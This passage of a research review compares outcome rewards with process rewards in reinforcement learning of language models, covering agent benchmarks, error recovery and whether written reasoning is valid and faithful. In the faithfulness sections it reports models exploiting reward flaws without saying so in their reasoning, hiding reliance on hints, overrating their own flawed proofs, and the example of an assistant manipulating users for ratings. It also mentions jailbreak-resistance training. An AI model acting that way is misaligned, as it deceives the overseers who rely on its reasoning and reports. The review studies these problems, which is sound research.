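The case for rewarding more than the outcome seems stronger for agents, because a long task contains many actions that could have caused a failure. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) argues that a final reward cannot separate the steps that helped from those that hurt in such tasks. Agents also usually see from the environment when an action has failed, which a model working on a mathematics problem does not.

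Many of these studies use ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In *RLVMR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had agents label their steps as planning, exploration or reflection. Simple rules rewarded steps that contributed to solving the task, and training combined these rewards with the outcome reward. Their 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 83.6% of tasks on the hardest unseen split, and they report fewer redundant actions and better error recovery. The labels make recovery easier to reward, but they also structure the agent's reasoning, which could help even without the extra reward.

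In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), adding a process reward to GRPO raised the share of ALFWorld tasks the agent solved within the 50-step limit from 66.3% to 90.0%. This gap is much larger than any in the mathematics studies. The figures come from three runs of each method.

In the same study, about 43% of the outcome-only agent's steps returned to a place it had already visited, and 17% had no effect. Some returns are necessary, such as going back to put an object where it belongs, but returns made up only 29% of steps in the tasks the agent solved. Rewarding individual actions could teach an agent to avoid needless returns, which would prevent errors as much as repair them.

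The agent with the process reward also took fewer steps, averaging 15.7 compared with 26.3. Most of that difference is because it failed less often, and every failed attempt uses all 50 steps. Among solved tasks, the averages were 11.9 and 14.2.

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) measures recovery more directly, by recording whether an agent follows an invalid action with a valid one. The new agent did this more often than the baseline, GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares individual turns as well as whole attempts. The new agent also finished episodes in an average of 12.5 steps, compared with 14.7 for the baseline. However, this measure can count a valid action as a recovery even if it does nothing to fix the original mistake.

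#### How strong the outcome-only agent could have been

Outcome rewards can produce higher scores on ALFWorld than plain GRPO's 66.3%. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 97.7% with GRPO after fine-tuning on "self-reflection" data, in which a model explains its own decisions. The same model reached between 77.6% and 96.9% with GRPO from other starting points. The setup was different, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 90.0% above. But they show that preparation before reinforcement learning can change an outcome-only result by 20 points, nearly as much as the process reward did.

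In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have underestimated outcome rewards for agents. They attribute this to small groups of attempts, which often contain no successes on hard tasks and so give GRPO no training signal. For a task with a success rate of 5%, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Developers often respond to the missing signal by adding partial credit or dropping the hardest tasks. Pu and colleagues instead keep the hard tasks and sample more attempts at every task.

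They also give equal weight to every token the agent writes. This avoids the length bias of ordinary GRPO, which matters here because attempts that include a recovery tend to be long. A penalty for drifting from the original model helps preserve variety when training repeats the same tasks many times.

They tested this approach on AppWorld, where an agent writes and runs Python code to do tasks in everyday applications. The reward was 1 if the result passed every test and 0 otherwise, and the model received no worked examples or step-by-step rewards. Qwen3-14B improved by more than 50 points and completed 86.9% of the tasks in the standard test set, topping the public leaderboard in February 2026.

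This result shows that an outcome reward can produce a strong agent on long tasks. It does not show which reward is better, because the systems on the leaderboard used different models and different surrounding software. Quadrupling the number of attempts also takes more computation, which might have gone into scoring steps instead. The study by Singh and colleagues suggests that more attempts can be the better use of that computation, although that finding concerns short mathematics solutions.

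### Starting from a failure

Researchers can also keep the same reward and change the situations in which the model practises. In the earlier calculation, better flagging increases an outcome reward in proportion to 1 − p, the share of first attempts that fail. If every attempt begins with a failure, that share is 100%, and the model can earn the outcome reward only by recovering.

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to train models to abandon unsafe reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,500 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones. A separate guard model reads the reasoning as the model writes it and marks the point where it becomes unsafe. The method cuts the text there and stores it. In later attempts, the model must continue from the stored text.

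The reward depends only on the final response, which must be safe and, if the request is harmless, must not be a refusal. The method keeps replacing old stored text with new examples, so the model practises on the kinds of failure it currently produces. This addresses the problem Kumar and colleagues found in fine-tuning, where examples of past mistakes did not prepare the model for its new ones.

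Zhang and colleagues report that models trained with their method recover from unsafe reasoning and resist unfamiliar jailbreaks better than models trained with the alternatives they tested. One alternative, RECAP, also uses reinforcement learning on responses that begin with flawed reasoning, but takes those beginnings from a fixed set. The comparison is therefore relevant to whether a model benefits from practising on its own failures.

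It is less clear how far this applies to mathematics. A model that has begun to plan a harmful answer can earn the reward by refusing, without working out where its reasoning went wrong, but a model that has written 6 × 24 = 124 has to find and replace the false product. The guard model also provides information about where the failure began, which an ordinary outcome reward does not. For arithmetic, a developer would need another way to find the wrong step, or would have to start from random points in failed solutions.

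Another approach is supervised training on failed branches. Beresnev and colleagues do this with Pyligent, a method based on the theory of the Diligent Learner. They report that it scored 72.7 points higher on a task with hidden graphs than fine-tuning on perfect solutions, an approach the theory predicts will fail. The result supports that prediction, but it does not show that training on failed branches works better than reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

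Learning to backtrack is not always worthwhile. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared models that search and backtrack within one long response with models that make several independent attempts, giving both the same amount of computation. Backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on Countdown, the number game in which Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking helped reinforcement learning. These findings are compatible because a habit of backtracking can help a model learn from an outcome reward and still be a less efficient way to search than making independent attempts.

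### The gains that remain against a matched baseline

In seven of the mathematics comparisons, both versions had the same starting point and about the same budget: SCoRe with and without its bonus, the three *S2r* models and the three RISE models. The recovery-aware reward changed final accuracy by −2.1 to +1.8 points, averaging +0.3. Singh and colleagues gained 1.9 points on one model by doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO, so differences of this size do not establish an advantage for either reward.

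Rewarding accurate judgements has a much more reliable effect on judging. RISE improved the accuracy of models' judgements by 23 to 48 points with little extra training. Without that reward, the models were only slightly more accurate than if they had approved every answer. A developer who wants a model to rank its own answers, or to admit that an answer is probably wrong, therefore has a good reason to reward accurate judgements directly.

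For agents, the process reward's 24-point advantage over plain GRPO is too large to attribute to tuning alone. But the starting point can matter almost as much, and the comparison does not show whether the agent repaired more mistakes or made fewer.

Only *S2r* measured repairs under both kinds of reward starting from the same fine-tuned model. Either reward made repairs more frequent. The model had already learned from examples to check and retry, and rewarding the final answer was enough to make it better at both.

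## Whether correct answers rest on sound and faithful reasoning

Most comparisons of rewards are based on how many answers are right. But a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps, or write correct steps that had little to do with how it reached the answer. An outcome reward gives these solutions the same credit as solutions in which sound reasoning led to the answer.

### Three properties of a correct solution

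Suppose a model answers the question about the baker's rolls in two lines:

1. 6 × 24 = 124.
2. 124 − 95 = 49, so 49 rolls are left.

The answer is right, but both lines are false, because 6 × 24 is 144 and 124 − 95 is 29. The model may have used the correct product internally even though it had written 124. If so, it repaired its error without writing the correction.

This solution lacks trace validity because its steps are wrong. It is also unfaithful if the model used 144, since a reader would think 49 came from 124. The five-line solution in the first section repairs the same error openly, so readers can follow the repair, but as noted there, it may still be unfaithful.

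Other written errors carry through to the last line but are harmless because the calculation there removes them. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 when the question asks for |x|, which is 5 either way.

### An early comparison on school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared supervising a model's final answers with supervising its reasoning steps, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. In the outcome-only version, they prompted the model with five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each problem, fine-tuned the model on those with the right final answer, and repeated the procedure. In the process-based version, they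 fine-tuned the model on worked solutions written by people.

Human raters then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions per model that had reached the right final answer. The learned scorer in the table is a second model that Uesato and colleagues trained to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right.

| Training | Choice among 96 samples | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
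|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers only | Learned scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Learned scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Learned scorer's ratings | Learned scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |

With majority voting, the outcome-only model gave almost as many right answers as the one trained on worked solutions, but more of its right answers contained a wrong step. In one example, the question asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The model writes that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the right answer, 12.

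The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. For the model trained on worked solutions, the corresponding figures are 4.8% and 18.0%.

These results show that training on worked solutions produced better steps than selecting solutions by their final answers. They do not show that training on final answers made the steps worse, because there is no step-error rate for the prompted model before training. When Uesato and colleagues added final-answer training to the model trained on worked solutions, its step-error rate rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change that was not statistically significant.

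The learned scorer was trained only on final answers, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Training the solver on the scorer's ratings, instead of directly on final answers, cut the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. Final answers were therefore enough to improve the steps when a second model first learned from them to judge the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to mathematics.

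### Whether final-answer rewards also improve the steps

Correct answers with flawed reasoning become more common on harder problems. According to a survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), the ProcessBench study found invalid reasoning behind as many as 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that GRPO reduces such flaws without rewarding the reasoning steps.

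Their argument assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let p be the share of sampled solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution has the right answer, β the same chance for an unsound one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, the average advantages are:

sound solutions: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound solutions: −p(α − β) / σ

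If 30% of solutions use sound reasoning (p = 0.3), and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) while unsound ones do so 30% of the time (β = 0.3), then 48% of answers are right and the standard deviation of the reward, σ, is about 0.5. Sound solutions then have an average advantage of +0.84 and unsound ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning.

An unsound solution that happens to reach the right answer has an advantage of +1.04, the same as a sound one. Training discourages unsound reasoning only because that reasoning leads to wrong answers more often. This effect weakens on questions the model nearly always answers correctly. If 97.5% of answers to a question are right, about two-thirds of groups of 16 answers contain no wrong ones, and those groups provide no training signal in GRPO, even if the reasoning is poor.

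#### Counting only sound solutions

To test their theory, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K solutions has both a right answer and sound reasoning. If D of G sampled solutions meet both conditions, the estimate is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K solutions from n. Ordinary pass@K uses the same formula, with D as the number of right answers. If 8 of 16 solutions have the right answer but only 2 of those are sound, pass@4 is 96% and CoT-Pass@4 is 45%.

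The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from an updated DeepSeek-R1. It checked each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues calculated results separately for solutions that passed at least one, at least two or all three checks. They also reviewed some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand. Requiring three passes would nearly eliminate false approvals if the judge's mistakes were independent, but it may well miss the same flaw each time.

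They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained on final answers. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up on pass@K as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, MATH500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

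False approvals are unlikely to explain the AIME gap, since they would mainly help the base model, which more often reaches right answers through flawed reasoning. False rejections could contribute to the gap. The judge's instructions treat missing steps as a flaw, so the judge may have rejected brief but sound solutions, and training may have taught the model to write out more steps. The instructions do not specify how to treat an error that the model later corrects, so CoT-Pass@K is a poor measure of recovery.

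In their own training run, the share of correct answers that rested on sound reasoning began rising almost immediately and kept rising. But after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and many of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The formula would predict this once wrong answers become rare.

Saha and colleagues describe the results reported in a 2026 version of the paper as mixed. They quote its suggestion that a distilled model "may already master" much of the reasoning that final-answer training could teach. In their own experiments, models followed the rules of a maze better after reinforcement learning.

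#### A more cautious reading

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, warn that reasoning with no visible errors may still be unsound. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, then had GPT-4o label false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic mistakes and formatting errors in its solutions. They call a solution coherent if it has none of these errors. Coherence in this sense is necessary for valid reasoning but not sufficient.

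On problems that only the trained model solved, it gave coherent solutions to about 85%, and the base model gave them to 0%. The base model had to score 0% because the measure counts a solution as coherent only if its answer is right. For the same reason, the results cannot support the paper's claim that training improves coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions. The comparison on problems that both models solved is more informative, and the trained model did better there too, with coherent solutions to as many as 96%.

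Even that result is uncertain, because GPT-4o's labels were correct for only 57.8% of the solutions in a human-labelled test set. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because both find fewer apparent errors after final-answer training, and Samineni and colleagues did not measure whether the reasoning was valid. Wen and colleagues provide the better evidence that the reasoning steps improve, but it comes mainly from two sets of competition problems.

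### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result

Mang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on the same 9,000 problems for 200 steps. One copy received an outcome reward, and the other received a score from 0 to 10 for its whole solution, based on criteria that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for each problem. A typical criterion might require the solution to check that it never divides by zero. A second 4-billion-parameter model, trained on Gemini's scores, graded the solutions.

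On AIME 2024, the outcome-trained model found at least one solution that Gemini judged sound for 26.7% of problems in 1,024 attempts, compared with 62.6% for the rubric-trained model. Part of this difference arose because the rubric-trained model reached the right answer at least once on more problems, 83.9% compared with 57.9%. Among the problems each model solved, the share with at least one sound solution was also higher for the rubric-trained model, at 75% compared with 46%.

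The mix of errors also changed. The table shows how many right answers had each kind of flaw.

| Flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result appears without a derivation | 175 | 50 |
| Operation used without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The last row would include silent repairs, so rewarding better reasoning may have made them more common. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer derivations, which give the model more chances to make small mistakes. They did not count how often the model corrected an error openly.

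The sharp fall in "miracle steps", shown in the first row, also matters for faithfulness. When the outcome-trained model had to answer without writing any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of problems whose solutions had contained miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The model may have memorised some of these answers during pretraining and jumped to them when its derivation failed. However, allowing 64 guesses is generous, and the gap could also arise if the problems with miracle steps were easier.

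The comparison is less clear because Gemini both wrote the criteria for the rubric-trained model and judged the final solutions. Its criteria gave that model information that the outcome-trained model lacked, and Gemini could have missed the same flaws in both roles. Human checks found that its judgements were generally accurate and did not favour the rubric-trained model. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the benefit of using criteria from that of having such a strong model write them.

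#### Proofs and honest self-assessment

A proof may have no final answer to check, so Shao and colleagues trained a verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2 on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). At first, they rewarded the verifier only for predicting these scores. It could earn full credit on a flawed proof by predicting the right score but inventing the reasons for it, much as a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps.

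To prevent this, they trained another model to check whether the flaws the verifier reported existed and justified its score, and included that model's rating in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at predicting scores stayed the same, so the scores alone would not have revealed the improvement in reasoning. But the model that measured quality also supplied part of the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned to satisfy that model.

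Similarly, when asked to assess its own proof, the proof-writing model tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment along with good proofs. The trained model's scores for its own proofs were accurate enough to pick out better-than-average ones from 32 attempts. Repeated revision also improved the proofs, and readers can see what the model is trying to repair because it describes the flaws before rewriting.

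With a large amount of computation for search and checking, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The published comparisons are with other developers' models, so they do not show how much the self-assessment reward contributed.

#### Steps that use the right evidence

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a step-level reward to questions that require combining facts from several documents. A verifier checks whether each step uses only the evidence needed for the answer. If a solution has a positive advantage, steps that pass this check receive the full update and steps that fail receive a smaller one. If the advantage is negative, steps that fail receive the full penalty and steps that pass receive a smaller one, so the model keeps more of its correct work when the final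 answer is wrong.

Compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods, this approach raised the rate of correct responses by an average of 1.6 percentage points and lowered the rate of false answers by 4.7. The share of supported steps rose by 31.1% during training on familiar kinds of task and by 6.5% on others. Gui and colleagues call supported steps "faithful", but they measure something closer to validity, since a model could settle on an answer first and then cite the right documents.

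There is good evidence that rewarding the reasoning can increase the share of right answers that rest on valid steps. But in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, the model trained only to match reference steps produced fewer valid solutions than the one trained on outcomes. The successful methods usually relied on extra information, such as worked solutions, detailed criteria or experts' scores. Uesato and colleagues' learned scorer is the main exception.

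### Whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

Faithfulness is harder to measure than validity. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note that they had no separate way to learn a model's internal reasoning. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as adding a hint to the question, as Chua and Evans (2025) did in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* If a model normally answers 49 but answers 29 when the question mentions that a teacher got 29, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

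Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used tests of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the reasoning models they tested mentioned relying on hints less than 20% of the time. They also tracked faithfulness during training with an outcome reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that faithfulness rose at first but levelled off well before the models mentioned every hint they used. When training made a model exploit flaws in the reward more often, its reasoning did not become more likely to mention this.

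An outcome reward may therefore improve faithfulness up to a point, while a reward for the reasoning could make it worse. The survey reports that models trained on outcome rewards did better on hint tests than models trained with scorers that evaluate the written reasoning. These scorers evaluate only the text, not the process that produced the answer, so they can give a high score to a plausible but false explanation. The survey concludes that no current method reliably improves faithfulness on broader measures.

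#### When an open repair counts as unfaithful

*RFEval*, a newer benchmark by Han, Lee and Do (2026), tests whether a model's reasoning affects its answer. They tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems, from mathematics and programming to legal decisions. They began each model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a different conclusion from the one it normally reached. To count as faithful, the model had to explain any change of position within its response, both with and without the planted argument. The planted argument also had to change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer.

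The table applies these rules to a model that normally answers 49, after an argument that ends with 29.

| Response | Explains its change of position | Planted argument changes the conclusion | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers 29 | No change to explain | Yes | Yes |
| Points out that 6 × 24 is 144 and answers 49 | Yes | No | No |
| Answers 49 without mentioning the error | No | No | No |

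Under these rules, a model that openly corrects the planted error and returns to its usual answer counts as unfaithful. A model could therefore score lower because it got better at recovering from errors. Still, most failures came from unexplained changes of position, so silent repairs probably matter more than open ones.

Models were unfaithful in 49.7% of cases. Their average faithfulness score was 28.1% in mathematics and 24.2% in programming, compared with 70.2% for legal decisions. The study suggests that models silently correct errors more often in mathematics and programming because a single error usually makes the result wrong in those fields.

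The benchmark also compared versions of two models with different training:

| Training | MiMo-7B | OLMo-3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the scores by 14 and 10 points. It hardly changed the score when applied directly to MiMo's base model, so an outcome reward does not always lower it. The study suggests that current rewards encourage correct answers and the right format without encouraging consistency. But models tend to recover from planted errors more often after reinforcement learning, which could account for part of the fall.

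To show that a step-aware reward improves faithfulness, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with and without it, then give both the same hints or planted arguments. Neither Yanda Chen and colleagues nor the *RFEval* study made that comparison. Gui and colleagues tested only whether the steps used the right evidence.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes the usual form of outcome-based training as limited to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming. For an essay or a piece of advice, developers must rely on something like a person's rating. This weakens the mechanism Wen and colleagues describe, which depends on sound reasoning succeeding more often than unsound reasoning. If a persuasive but unsound argument gets the same rating as a sound one, α − β is zero and training does not favour sound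 reasoning, and if it gets a higher rating, training favours unsound reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues expected feedback on final answers and feedback on reasoning steps to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. Their contrasting example is an assistant that earns higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. In some tasks, people also need the reasoning. A student needs correct steps, and someone who asks a factual question may be unable to trust the answer without its sources.

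Proofs in a formal language avoid this difficulty because programs such as Lean can check every step, so rewarding proofs that pass also rewards valid steps. Proofs in ordinary language require a judge, so DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a learned scorer of the kind DeepSeek avoided for R1-Zero. Shao and colleagues kept retraining this scorer as the proofs improved. They had it examine each new proof many times and then checked whether the flaws it reported were real, which is easier than finding flaws. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labels entirely.

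Feedback on steps requires someone who can recognise a good step. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where engineers can measure a layout's size and power use but need detailed expertise to judge each design decision. When the result and the steps are both hard to judge, replacing an outcome reward with a process reward does not remove the difficulty.
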